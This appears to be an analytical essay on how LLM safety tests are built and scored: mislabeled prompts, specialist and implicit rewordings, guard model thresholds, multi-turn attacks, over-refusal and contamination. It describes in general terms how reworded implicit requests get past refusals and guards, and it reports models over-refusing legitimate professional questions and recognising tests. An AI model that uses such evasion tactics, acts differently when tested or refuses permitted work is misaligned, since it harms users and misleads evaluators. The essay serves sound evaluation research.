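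The labels for one medical question, how to perform Durkan's test, are harder to defend. In this test, an examiner presses on the patient's wrist for up to 30 seconds to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Claude and Qwen classed the question as unqualified professional advice, on the grounds that an untrained person might do the test badly or misread the result. Gemini classed it as harmless but would lose a majority vote. A medical student could easily ask the same question, and so could a patient who wanted to know what to expect at an appointment.

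The models' labels are sometimes inconsistent. In one example, the models labelled a request for a latency arbitrage strategy, which profits from short delays between price updates in different markets. Claude and Gemini classed the request as fraud, while Qwen classed it as harmless. When the models labelled an answer that provided such a strategy, all three reversed their labels. A majority vote would class the request as harmful and the answer as harmless, though both concern the same trading practice.

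Choi and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such labels occur. They would presumably reply that the harm in arbitrage betting is real but visible only to an expert. That may be true of some prompts, but an independent expert should check the claim.

### How wrong labels change the ASR

Suppose a tester has 1,000 supposedly harmful prompts, of which 120 are harmless. That 12% share is realistic for unchecked machine-written prompts. TRIDENT's reviewers rejected about 12% of their machine-written candidates, although a single dissenting reviewer was enough to reject a prompt.

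The model gives harmful answers to 44 (5%) of the 880 truly harmful prompts and, as it should, answers all 120 harmless ones. If the judge treats every prompt as harmful and counts every helpful answer as a success, the total is 164, and the tester reports an ASR of 16.4%, more than three times the true rate.

In general, if e is the share of harmless prompts and a is the true ASR:

reported ASR = e + (1 − e) × a

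| Share of harmless prompts | Reported ASR if the true ASR is 5% | Reported ASR if the true ASR is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| 12% | 16.4% | 29.6% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 36.0% |

The relative error is largest for the safest models. With 12% harmless prompts, the reported rate is 3.3 times the true one if the true ASR is 5%, but only 1.5 times if it is 20%. Harmless prompts also shrink the differences between models. A model with a true ASR of 10% is twice as likely to give a harmful answer as one at 5%, but their reported rates would be 20.8% and 16.4%.

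Wrong labels can also make an overcautious model look safer. A second model that also answered 44 of the harmful prompts but refused half of the harmless ones would have a reported ASR of 10.4% instead of 16.4%. Yet it would be no better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with legitimate ones. A developer who trained a model to score well on this set would teach it to refuse questions like the one about the wrist test.

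The error would be smaller if the judge assessed the harm in each answer instead of only checking whether the model complied. If it classed the answers to the 120 harmless prompts as harmless, it would count only the 44 harmful answers, and the reported ASR would be 4.4%. That is slightly too low, because the harmless prompts still count in the total, but it is much closer to the true rate.

### Checking a random sample

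A team that can't afford to have experts review 10,000 machine-written prompts can ask them to check a random 300. If they find that 36 are harmless, the estimated error rate is 36/300, or 12%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300) = 0.037

The true share of harmless prompts is therefore probably between about 8% and 16%. With three reviewers per prompt, the check takes 45 hours and costs $2,250 at $50 an hour, or $6,750 at $150.

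The tester can use this estimate to correct the reported ASR by turning the earlier formula round:

true ASR = (reported ASR − e) ÷ (1 − e)

The corrected ASR is 5%, given a reported ASR of 16.4% and an error rate of 12%. But the true ASR could be almost 9% if the error rate is at the bottom of its likely range, or about 1% if it is at the top. The formula also works only if the model answers every harmless prompt and the judge counts all those answers as harmful.

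It is usually better to calculate the ASR from the 264 prompts that the experts confirmed as harmful. If the model gave harmful answers to 13 of them, its ASR would be 4.9%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. This range is narrower than the one from the correction, and the tester doesn't need to guess how the judge treats harmless prompts. The other 9,700 prompts are still useful for finding failures, which the experts can then check individually.

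The experts should record their own labels before seeing the models' labels. They should also check some prompts from every field. If 12% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 100 prompts each in finance, medicine and law would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points per field. That would be enough to show whether medical labels were much worse than financial ones, which the review of ExpGuard could not show.

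If there is money left, experts could review the prompts that other classifiers label differently. Choi and colleagues ran four general guard models on their test set, and at least three of the models gave the wrong answer, according to the label, on 327 prompts, or 14%. Some of these prompts are probably just difficult, but others may be mislabeled. Experts would probably find more errors per hour in this group than in a random sample, but they couldn't use it to estimate the error rate of the whole set because it isn't representative.

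Experts who check a sample of prompts can find errors in them, but won't discover that the set has no prompts about 401(k) plans or that a filter has deleted the subtlest ones. To look for such gaps, a team could ask practitioners to write 100 prompts without seeing the machine-written set, then search the set for close matches. Choi and colleagues used a matching program to compare their data with older datasets. If 40 of the 100 prompts had no match, about 30% to 50% of the requests these practitioners would think of are probably missing. At 15 minutes per prompt and $50 an hour, the writing would cost $1,250, and the team could add the missing prompts to its set.

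## What do test results miss without domain-specific prompts?

A test that uses only general prompts can miss harmful answers that a model would give to a banker or a doctor. Three teams have measured parts of this gap, and their results suggest that a prompt's wording matters more than its subject. If a specialist prompt states its harmful aim, recent models refuse it about as reliably as they refuse a request about burglary. They give harmful answers more often when the wording is less explicit, although some of those prompts may not deserve a refusal.

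General tests with explicit prompts also find fewer and fewer failures. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports near-zero rates of harmful answers to plainly worded requests for the leading models of early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-max, for example, averaged 0.33%. A developer can't tell from such a figure whether the model would refuse every kind of harmful request or only the familiar ones.

### Subject and wording

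Zheng and colleagues gave the same models both general and specialist prompts, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. They used 200 prompts from each set, with the StealthGraph prompts split evenly among medicine, finance, law and education. Three language models evaluated the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two classified it as helping the user achieve the harmful aim.

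The first group was mostly older models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The second group was Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for each group.

| Prompt set | Field | Wording | Six older models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | General | Explicit | 6.9% | 6.7% |
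| Do-Not-Answer | General | Explicit | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| HarmfulQA | General | Explicit | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| StealthGraph, explicit | Specialist | Explicit | 15.2% | 5.0% |
| TRIDENT | Specialist | Mixed | Not tested | 6.0% |
| StealthGraph, implicit | Specialist | Implicit | 61.6% | 17.3% |

On the newer models, specialist subject matter alone did not raise the ASR. The ASR was 5.0% for the explicit specialist prompts and 6.7% for AdvBench, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 200 prompts per set.

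The results for the older models are less clear. Their ASR on the explicit specialist prompts fell between their ASRs on the general sets, so the effect of the subject depends on which general set a tester uses for comparison. It also depends on how the tester scores the answers. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with StrongREJECT, which scores how concrete and usable the harmful guidance is, the explicit specialist prompts had an ASR of 18.8%, slightly below the 19.7% for Do-Not-Answer.

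Less explicit wording made a much larger difference, roughly quadrupling the average ASR on specialist prompts for the older models and more than tripling it for the newer ones. Mixtral had the highest ASR of the older models on every set in the table, but the average for the other five still rose from 10.3% on the explicit specialist prompts to 58.7% on the implicit ones.

Newness alone probably doesn't explain why the implicit prompts did well. Developers may have trained their models to refuse AdvBench's prompts, which have been public since 2023. But the explicit StealthGraph prompts were as new as the implicit ones, came from the same kinds of concepts, and still drew few harmful answers from the newer models.

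TRIDENT's low attack success rate shows that indirect phrasing doesn't always get a harmful prompt past a model's refusals. Hui and colleagues class 54% of its prompts as indirect or only implied requests, and the rest as direct. Yet their example of an indirect request, which asks how to hide a financial report, still names the misconduct, so a model can refuse it without knowing much about finance.

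The averages also hide large differences between models. Testing Qwen3.5-Plus only on the general sets, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, would have found almost nothing wrong. It gave a harmful answer to one of the 200 AdvBench prompts and to none from HarmfulQA, but to 27 of the implicit specialist prompts.

For the other two newer models, testing with HarmfulQA, a general set, would have shown that they did not refuse everything. GLM-5 gave harmful answers to 28 HarmfulQA prompts and 33 implicit specialist prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro gave them to 36 and 44. Differences of this size could be due to chance, though the two sets may still expose different weaknesses.

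Which of two models appears safer can depend on whether the test is general or specialist. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%, compared with 8.5% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. On the implicit specialist prompts, Flash's ASR was 47% and Pro's was 22%. Flash and Pro are different product lines, so this doesn't show how one model changed over time, but a bank choosing between them would care about the specialist results.

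No dataset in the comparison is both general and implicit. The closest is WildJailbreak, a general set designed to get past a model's refusals. It averaged 11.5% on the newer models, roughly midway between the explicit and implicit specialist prompts. This suggests that wording accounts for part of the gap in any field, but WildJailbreak's prompts differ from StealthGraph's in too many ways to tell how much.

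### Prompts chosen because they had worked

Zheng and colleagues' highest figures are 84.9% for the older models and 26.5% for the newer ones. These come from a subset of the implicit prompts that another model had already answered harmfully.

While making the implicit prompts, the team tried each rewording on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. If Llama gave a harmful answer, they kept that version and marked it as successful. Otherwise they tried again, up to ten times. The share of successes ranged across fields from 29% in medicine to 43%.

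The team selected prompts that got past Llama, which wasn't one of the nine models in the later tests. But developers train their models on similar text and use similar safety training, so a prompt that gets past one model is more likely to get past another. The 84.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would give a harmful answer to a typical implicit request, and is probably too high.

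The successful prompts also make up part of the full implicit set, so they raise its ASR too. A rough calculation can separate them from the rest:

ASR of the full set = s × ASR of successes + (1 − s) × ASR of the rest

If the share of successes (s) is 36%, the middle of the reported range, the remaining prompts had an ASR of about 48% on the older models and 12% on the newer ones. With s at 29% or 43%, these figures change by only a few points. These figures depend on the assumption that the 200 test prompts contain the same share of successes as the whole collection.

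The selection therefore explains only part of the gap. Even on the prompts that Llama never answered harmfully, the newer models gave harmful answers more than twice as often as on the explicit specialist prompts. The 12% rate may be too low for ordinary implicit prompts, because the prompts behind it were ones that Llama had not answered harmfully in repeated attempts.

A second kind of selection, the harmfulness filter described earlier, lowered the ASR of the explicit specialist prompts. The prompts that passed it are probably also easier for other models to recognise as harmful. Without the filter, explicit specialist prompts might have drawn more harmful answers, so the claim that subject matter makes no difference is best supported for requests that look obviously harmful.

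TRIDENT has a similar bias, because it required all reviewers to agree, which probably removed many subtle cases. An attack success rate of 6.0% on TRIDENT describes how models respond to clear misconduct, and they may do worse on the ambiguous cases that professionals meet more often.

### Checking that the reworded prompts are harmful

Making a harmful request less explicit also makes it more like a legitimate question. If the rewording goes too far, some prompts in the set become harmless, which can inflate the ASR, as described earlier.

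Zheng and colleagues ran their automatic check for harmful intent on each rewording and again on the finished dataset. The three judges then checked whether answers served the harmful aim, which is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal. But all of these checks relied on language models, and the team reports no human review of the reworded prompts, by specialists or anyone else.

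Some of the published examples raise the opposite doubt, because their harmful aim is still easy to see. In one, a request to misuse boarding-school pupils' data becomes a longer and more formal question about using the data to breach their "personal information security". The question requires no knowledge of teaching, and few teachers would write it that way. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from unusual, formal language rather than from an aim that only a specialist could infer. But odd language probably isn't the whole explanation, because Do-Not-Answer had a higher perplexity than the implicit prompts and a much lower attack success rate.

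Some evidence also suggests that prompts drift in meaning as they are repeatedly reworded. In one experiment, raising the limit from ten attempts to 30 increased the share of successes from 29% to 45%, while the average similarity in meaning between the original and final prompts fell from 0.60 to 0.56, where 1 is identical. The fall is small, but some of the extra successes could be prompts that had lost part of their harmful intent.

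How much this matters depends on the model. By the formula for wrong labels given earlier, harmless prompts would have to make up about 55% of the implicit set to explain its whole lead over the explicit prompts on the older models, which seems implausible. On the newer models, 13% would be enough, close to the 12% of machine-written candidates that TRIDENT's reviewers rejected. This calculation assumes that the judges counted helpful answers to harmless prompts as harmful, which their instructions should have made less common. Still, the newer result matters most for current models, and a moderate number of harmless prompts could overturn it. A specialist review of the 200 test prompts would resolve much of this uncertainty.

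### Training on specialist prompts

General test prompts are often reused as training data, so a model may not learn to refuse the kinds of harmful requests that the tests leave out. Zheng and colleagues studied this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They first taught it to follow instructions, then trained separate copies on 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, using a different dataset for each copy.

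| Source of the 200 examples | ASR on HarmfulQA | ASR on explicit specialist prompts | ASR on implicit specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 63.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| AdvBench | 11.0% | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 12.5% | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| StealthGraph, explicit | 9.0% | Not tested | 14.5% |
| StealthGraph, implicit | 15.5% | 20.5% | Not tested |

General examples from AdvBench were enough to teach the model to refuse most explicit specialist prompts. After training, its ASR on these fell from 81% to 11%, the same as on HarmfulQA. The training worked less well on implicit prompts, where the ASR was still 36%.

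The copy trained on explicit specialist prompts did much better, with an ASR of 14.5% on the implicit ones. Its training examples contained no indirect wording, so their subject matter seems to have helped. A model trained to refuse requests about investment fraud may be more likely to recognise the same scheme in vaguer language than one trained mostly on requests about bombs.

Another explanation is that the training and test prompts were too similar. The implicit prompts are rewordings of explicit ones from the same collection, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the originals of the test prompts out of the training examples. The model may therefore have learned to refuse plainer versions of some test prompts, an advantage that AdvBench did not have. A fairer test would train a model on prompts about one set of financial concepts and test it on prompts about another,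 preferably written by a different team.

Training on implicit examples didn't always give better results. The copy trained on them had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.5% on the explicit specialist prompts, almost twice that of the copy trained on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, another general set, the ASR was 24.5% for the copy trained on implicit examples and 16.0% for the AdvBench copy. A developer would probably want to train on a mixture of both kinds.

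The experiment also doesn't show how many legitimate questions the trained models would refuse. Zheng and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score fell from 49.8 to between 42.7 and 43.6, a similar loss for every dataset they used. But a model could answer multiple-choice questions and still refuse a customer who asks how offshore trusts work.

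### Specialised models

Hui and colleagues tested 19 models on TRIDENT: eight general models, nine specialised in finance, law or medicine, and two versions of Llama Guard. They sent each prompt three times, without standing instructions, and tested specialised models only in their own field. Lower scores on the 1-to-5 scale mean safer responses.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the general models. The open models were weaker, and some first refused, then gave part of the help anyway. Several specialised models had the worst scores, especially in law and finance. FS-LLaMA, for instance, helped with the request to show clients only the profitable years, while FinGPT, another finance model, refused it.

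Hui and colleagues suggest that specialised models comply with unethical requests because these resemble the ordinary questions the models learned to answer. A legal model may treat a request to abuse court procedure as a client's question about tactics. The training data may also contain few examples of when to refuse. Two specialised models, AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca, scored somewhat better than others, possibly because their data included clearer examples of following the rules.

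These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm them. Most of the specialised models are small, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their developers had fewer resources for safety training than OpenAI or Google. FS-LLaMA comes from a project on classifying the sentiment of financial text, which has little to do with refusing clients' requests. DISC-LawLLM is a Chinese model, so the team had to translate the prompts for it. A small general model of the same age might have done just as badly.

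*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, comes closer to isolating the effect of specialisation. It compares the II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they are based on. The medical versions were less safe, and the loss was larger for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one, so small size does not fully explain it. Other medical models also scored below general ones of similar size. The test uses three-turn conversations, whereas TRIDENT uses single questions.

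A hospital can't assume that a model will stay safe after further training on medical text, so it has to repeat the safety test on the finished model. It is less clear whether that test needs specialist prompts, because neither study reports how the specialised models did on a general set such as AdvBench. If further training had weakened their refusals on all topics, a general test might have revealed the problem too.

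Llama Guard 3 and 4 scored well on TRIDENT, and version 4 came close to GPT-4o. But both are guard models, which normally output labels rather than advice, so they had little opportunity to give harmful help. Their scores are better evidence that safety training works than that a chatbot with the same training would be useful to a lawyer.

Two further checks support TRIDENT's results, but both are limited. Human annotators scored five models' answers to 25 financial prompts, and their scores differed from the automatic judges' by at most 0.3 points on average. They did not check answers in law or medicine. TRIDENT also tested the models on 2,000 harmless questions per field, and none refused more than 1.1%. These questions came from tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as FinQA, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse a calculation from a company report. To detect over-refusal, testers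 would need legitimate questions that look suspicious, such as a doctor asking when the law allows withholding a diagnosis.

Other researchers have begun to use the same data or ask the same question. *PolicyAlign* uses TRIDENT's legal and financial prompts, with GPT-4o as the only judge, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Hui and colleagues, who averaged two judges' scores. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) tests five general models but only one finance model, XuanYuan-13B, so any difference could come from the specialisation or from something else about that model.

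### Guard models

Choi and colleagues tested whether a guard model that works on general prompts also catches specialist ones. Their main comparison is between their own guard, ExpGuard, and WildGuard, a strong general guard. On their specialist test, ExpGuard's F1 score was 8.9 points higher for prompts (93.3 against 84.4) and 15.3 points higher for answers (92.7 against 77.4). On the public tests, the two scored almost the same.

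WildGuard's F1 score for prompts was nearly the same on the public and specialist sets, but only because it missed more harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms on the specialist set. It missed 7.7% of harmful prompts on the public sets and 24.7% on the specialist one, while its false alarm rate fell from 17.6% to 3.2%. A bank that looked only at the F1 score would not notice that the share of missed prompts had tripled.

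| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed, public sets | Harmful prompts missed, specialist set | False alarms, public sets | False alarms, specialist set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7.7% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 3.2% |
| AEGIS, stricter version | 16.2% | 21.9% | 28.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 32.0% | 26.9% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.8% | 41.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 38.4% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
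| ExpGuard | 8.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% | 2.4% |

Most of the guards missed more on the specialist set than on the public sets, although Llama Guard 2 missed less and raised many more false alarms. ShieldGemma was the extreme case, missing 90% and raising almost no false alarms, mainly because its threshold was too high. A guard gives each prompt a risk score and flags it if the score reaches the threshold. When Choi and colleagues set each guard's threshold to allow 5% false alarms, ShieldGemma caught 55% of the specialist prompts, not far below the 61% it caught on the public sets. It often gave harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but few of those scores reached its usual threshold.

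Poor calibration therefore explains some of the general guards' failures, and it is much easier to fix than missing knowledge. A bank could test the guard on a few hundred financial prompts with reliable labels, then lower the threshold. It would still need those prompts, because the public tests don't show that the usual threshold is wrong.

The threshold also explains much of ExpGuard's lead on answers. WildGuard missed 37% of harmful answers with a 1% false alarm rate, while ExpGuard missed 10% with a 7% rate. When both were set to allow 1% false alarms, each caught 64.2% of harmful answers. At a 5% false alarm rate, ExpGuard's lead was less than five percentage points.

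Specialist training data also explains little of ExpGuard's lead on specialist answers. When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard without that data, its score on those answers fell by less than a point, to 92.0. Most of the lead must come from something else, such as the rest of its training data or the model it is built on.

The advantage of specialist training is more convincing for prompts. With both guards set to allow 1% false alarms, ExpGuard caught 86% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 67%. Without specialist data, ExpGuard lost eight points of its nine-point lead over WildGuard. ExpGuard kept its lead when it used the same underlying model as WildGuard. Doubtful labels in medicine and law can't be the main reason for the lead, because ExpGuard led by 9.3 points on financial prompts, where bankers had checked the labels.

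ExpGuard's training prompts came from the same process as its test prompts. GPT-4o wrote the harmful and harmless prompts under different instructions, so a guard trained on thousands of them could learn to tell them apart by style as well as meaning. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 89.6, higher than every general guard, all of which were larger. That could mean the training data is excellent, or that the test is easy for a guard trained on similar prompts. Testing on prompts written by working bankers, doctors and lawyers would help distinguish these explanations.

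Some filters also did badly because of their scope. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.5 on the specialist prompts, compared with 37 on the public sets. Its developers built it for harms such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, whereas most of ExpGuard's harmful prompts concern fraud or planning a crime. A tool without a category for fraud will miss it in plain English too, so this result is weak evidence of how well the tool handles technical language.

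Zheng and colleagues found a similar complication when they tested Llama Guard 4. It let through 13.5% of their explicit specialist prompts and 52% of the implicit ones, which fits the pattern that implicit wording is harder to detect. But it also let through 57.5% of Do-Not-Answer and 59% of HarmfulQA, both general sets that they class as explicit. The rate for their own explicit prompts may be low partly because a filter had already removed those that a classifier scored as less obviously harmful.

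A guard's misses lead to harm only if the main model gives a harmful answer. Suppose a bank combines WildGuard, which misses 24.7% of harmful specialist prompts, with a model whose ASR on such prompts is 6%, the average for the newer models on TRIDENT. If their failures are independent, about 150 of every 10,000 harmful requests will get a harmful answer (0.247 × 0.06, or about 1.5%). If the guard misses every prompt that the model would answer, the number is 600. The bank can find out which figure is closer only by running the same specialist prompts through both systems.

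## Would better prompts be enough to make red-teaming realistic?

Better prompts would remove one weakness of current tests, but they wouldn't make the tests realistic on their own. A deployed model holds long conversations, serves professionals who have good reasons to ask about misconduct, and gives answers that people may act on. Its developer may also have trained it on the test prompts. There is also little evidence that implicit, domain-specific prompts are more realistic.

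### The claim that implicit prompts are more realistic

Zheng and colleagues write that implicit prompts "better reflect real-world threats" than explicit ones, because people with bad intentions usually conceal them and because implicit prompts get past defences that stop explicit ones. Both points are plausible, but the second shows only that the prompts are hard to block, not that anyone sends them. Zheng and colleagues criticise some earlier methods for maximising attack success instead of modelling what real users ask, but in the main text of their paper they do not compare their own prompts with user logs or documented misuse. They also acknowledge that automatic rewriting may miss some of the creativity of real attacks.

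A bank could test the claim with its own chatbot's logs. Bankers would read a random sample of conversations, pick out the harmful requests and record how many were implicit. They could then try to tell 50 real prompts from 50 machine-written ones, mixed together. If they got between 40 and 60 right, which could be chance, the machine-written prompts would at least sound real.

The overall attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the share of harmful requests that are implicit. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested had an average ASR of 5% on explicit specialist prompts and 17% on implicit ones. At those rates, a real service's overall ASR would be about 6% if a tenth of the harmful requests it received were implicit, and about 15% if four fifths were.

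Zheng and colleagues cite ToxicChat, a public dataset drawn from real conversations between users and a chatbot, as an example of a dataset that focuses on explicit attacks. If they are right, real harmful requests may often be explicit. But ToxicChat mainly covers offensive content, and a banker who wants to hide losses has more reason to be discreet than someone who wants a chatbot to write insults.

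Yu and colleagues' prompts from real users of Chinese services are better material for a comparison. They write that these prompts represent the actual distribution of harmful requests to commercial services and include evasion tactics missing from public datasets. Yet most of the sample they kept was benign. If that sample is representative, about 16% of the 46,742 real prompts, or some 7,500, were harmful. Language models assigned the final labels, so they may have labeled some subtle harmful requests as benign.

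Yu and colleagues then rewrote the real prompts, partly to make them more implicit and partly to add variety. They would have had less need to do this if most of the harmful prompts had already been implicit. In describing the process, they don't report how many were.

Public conversation logs could help too. Choi and colleagues combined samples from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with their machine-written specialist prompts. They say the specialist prompts approximate the variety of real harmful queries, but they don't report measuring this when they describe how they built the dataset. Their real prompts would have been a poor basis for comparison anyway, because the team selected them using labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged almost none of the specialist prompts in their later test. If a banker had asked for help with misconduct in those logs, the tool would probably have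 labelled the request harmless.

Developers' reports on misuse are another possible source. They describe real cases, but only ones that somebody noticed, so clumsy requests are probably overrepresented. Developers see far more than they publish. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), on the language model behind its Meta AI assistant, describes automated monitoring of live traffic and a system that looks for dangerous patterns in users' activity over long periods. A developer with such records could count the implicit requests without publishing any. Until someone does, the evidence supports calling implicit prompts harder, but not more realistic.

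### Single questions and conversations

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 19 of whom worked only with single questions. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse a dangerous request made outright but give detailed instructions in a longer conversation where the user hides the purpose. A research scientist similarly said that some applications rarely fail on the first message but fail more easily later.

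In Meta's tests with single messages, Muse Spark did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When another language model played a persistent attacker over several turns, the attack success rate against Muse Spark was 44.6%, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have thought Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 were about equally safe.

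Developers can reduce this weakness once they have measured it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives an ASR of 0.5% for the updated model and 25.2% for the original on the same benchmark. The original scored 44.6% in April, so the procedure probably changed, but the two July figures should be comparable.

The July report also describes a set of tests in which a language model played the user for 10 to 12 turns and tried to make Muse Spark 1.1 break a principle, such as following only legitimate instructions. In most of the worst cases on two of the principles, Muse Spark 1.1 refused several times and broke the principle only late in the conversation, so a test that stopped after one answer would have recorded a refusal.

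Even a small risk per message adds up. If a model had a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the turns were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten turns would be 18%:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

In real conversations, earlier turns give the model context for later ones, which can also make it safer. A single question about asset haircuts may be ambiguous, but if the user has already mentioned an auditor who mustn't find out, the model has more reason to refuse. Tests with isolated implicit prompts could therefore overstate some failures.

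A fixed list of prompts can't reproduce a conversation, because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Testers can use a simulated user instead, as Meta did, but then each model has a different conversation and the scores are harder to compare. To make the comparison fairer, Meta gives every model the same starting scenarios and the same amount of testing by the simulated user. It warns that the results don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use, because the simulated user is set up to provoke them. If the simulated user plays a banker, a real banker would also need to check its messages, as with machine-written prompts.

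### Answers that sound harmful but would not work

A jailbreak can appear to succeed but produce a useless answer. One student told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may produce inaccurate or fictional instructions. He scored answers with a list of harmful words, the StrongREJECT scale and a judge of his own, hoping their errors would offset one another. But three automatic judges that all lack specialist knowledge will miss the same mistakes in the answers.

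Stricter scoring helps only partly. Zheng and colleagues used judges that checked whether an answer served the harmful aim, but these were language models with only the text as evidence. Someone who has worked on a trading desk might see at once that an auditor would catch a proposed scheme.

A safety test that ignores whether harmful answers would work can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A gives harmful-sounding answers to 20 of 100 prompts, and specialists find that 4 of those answers would work. Model B gives only 10 such answers, but 8 would work. B has half the ASR of A but gives twice as many working answers. This could easily happen when one model is much more capable than the other. On Meta's tests of the hardest steps towards a chemical threat, Muse Spark scored 67%, while two open models scored zero.

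The main obstacle is the cost of specialist judgment. At the pace reported in *SciHazard*, having specialists judge 385 answers would cost about $28,000. It would be cheaper to screen every answer with an automatic judge and have specialists check only those marked as harmful. At an attack success rate of 6%, they would check 23 answers, for about $1,700. Specialists should also read a random 50 of the remaining answers, for another $3,700, because the automatic judge will have missed some harmful ones.

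How useful an answer is to the user is the right measure of harm when the user wants to do harm, but not when a patient asks in good faith, because inaccurate advice such as a wrong dose is dangerous to the patient. A judge who dismissed inaccurate answers as harmless would pass the medical answers that PatientSafetyBench, the set of patients' questions, is meant to catch. A test with both kinds of user therefore needs two marking schemes.

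### Professionals with good reasons to ask

Auditors ask how companies hide losses, and pharmacists ask which doses are fatal. A test set needs matched harmless prompts to show whether a model can distinguish such questions from harmful ones. A matched prompt keeps the subject and the technical terms but changes the purpose. For the request to obscure high haircuts, the match could be a question about how an auditor checks that a company has applied haircuts correctly.

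A harmful request can closely resemble a legitimate one, as in a legal example from Choi and colleagues about voir dire, the questioning of potential jurors before an American trial. Lawyers routinely use voir dire to look for jurors who may favour their side. The prompt counts as harmful because the user wants to exclude jurors with diverse viewpoints. A lawyer who asked how to uncover bias in the jury pool would use much the same vocabulary and deserve a full answer.

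Some of the clearest figures on over-refusal in a specialist field come from cybersecurity, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Meta tested four models on harmful and legitimate cybersecurity questions, and on OR-Bench, a general set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| Model | ASR on harmful cybersecurity requests | Legitimate cybersecurity requests refused | General harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) |
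|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.1% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.5 refused more of the general requests than Muse Spark 1.1 but far fewer of the cybersecurity ones, so a general over-refusal test would mislead a security company choosing between them. The attack success rates need some caution because Meta was comparing its own model with its competitors' models, and other developers may allow requests that Meta forbids.

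The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. In April, Meta found that Muse Spark refused 11.0% of legitimate cybersecurity questions in chat. The standard Meta AI assistant, which adds product instructions and other protections to the model, refused 30.3%. On OR-Bench, a general test, the assistant refused 5.1% of prompts and the bare model refused 8.0%. Someone who saw only the OR-Bench results might have concluded that the safeguards made the assistant more helpful, when they had nearly tripled refusals for security professionals.

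Meta's April comparison of chemistry and biology knowledge also provides indirect evidence. Meta left out Claude Opus 4.6 because the model refused so many of the questions, which included problems with laboratory procedures that an ordinary biologist might need to solve. The knowledge tested has both peaceful and dangerous uses, so some of the refusals may have been deliberate policy.

Figures on over-refusal in finance, medicine and law are weaker. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged a third of Bloomberg's ordinary business questions, but it is a guard model, not a chatbot. TRIDENT's harmless questions were too innocuous to test for over-refusal.

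Over-refusal affects many people because most users with suspicious-looking questions probably mean no harm. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 questions that mention concealment or fraud, and 20 of them are harmful. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful questions and 30% of the legitimate ones will turn away 19 people who meant harm and 294 who didn't. On a test set with only harmful prompts, the same model would have an excellent ASR of 5%.

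### Public prompts in training data

A public test becomes less useful when developers train on it, whether deliberately or by collecting text from the internet. Suppose a model has learned to refuse half the prompts in a public set because they were in its training data, and it gives harmful answers to 10% of the other half. Its attack success rate (ASR) would be 5% on the public set but 10% on new prompts.

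While reading through attempts at MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions, Meta's staff found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions. MLE-bench tests ability, so this is not direct evidence about harmful prompts, but harmful-prompt lists such as AdvBench are just as public.

Training on public prompts makes a model safer in some respects. In the fine-tuning experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training on AdvBench also reduced the ASR on CatQA, a general set the model had not seen, from 65.5% to 7.0%. But the ASR fell only from 90.0% to 55.5% on the implicit specialist prompts that had already got past another model.

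### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text for signs of suspicion. Meta did this for its model Muse Spark on nine alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and flattery. According to the summary of Meta's report, the model expressed suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal tests. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which match the results for the individual tests.

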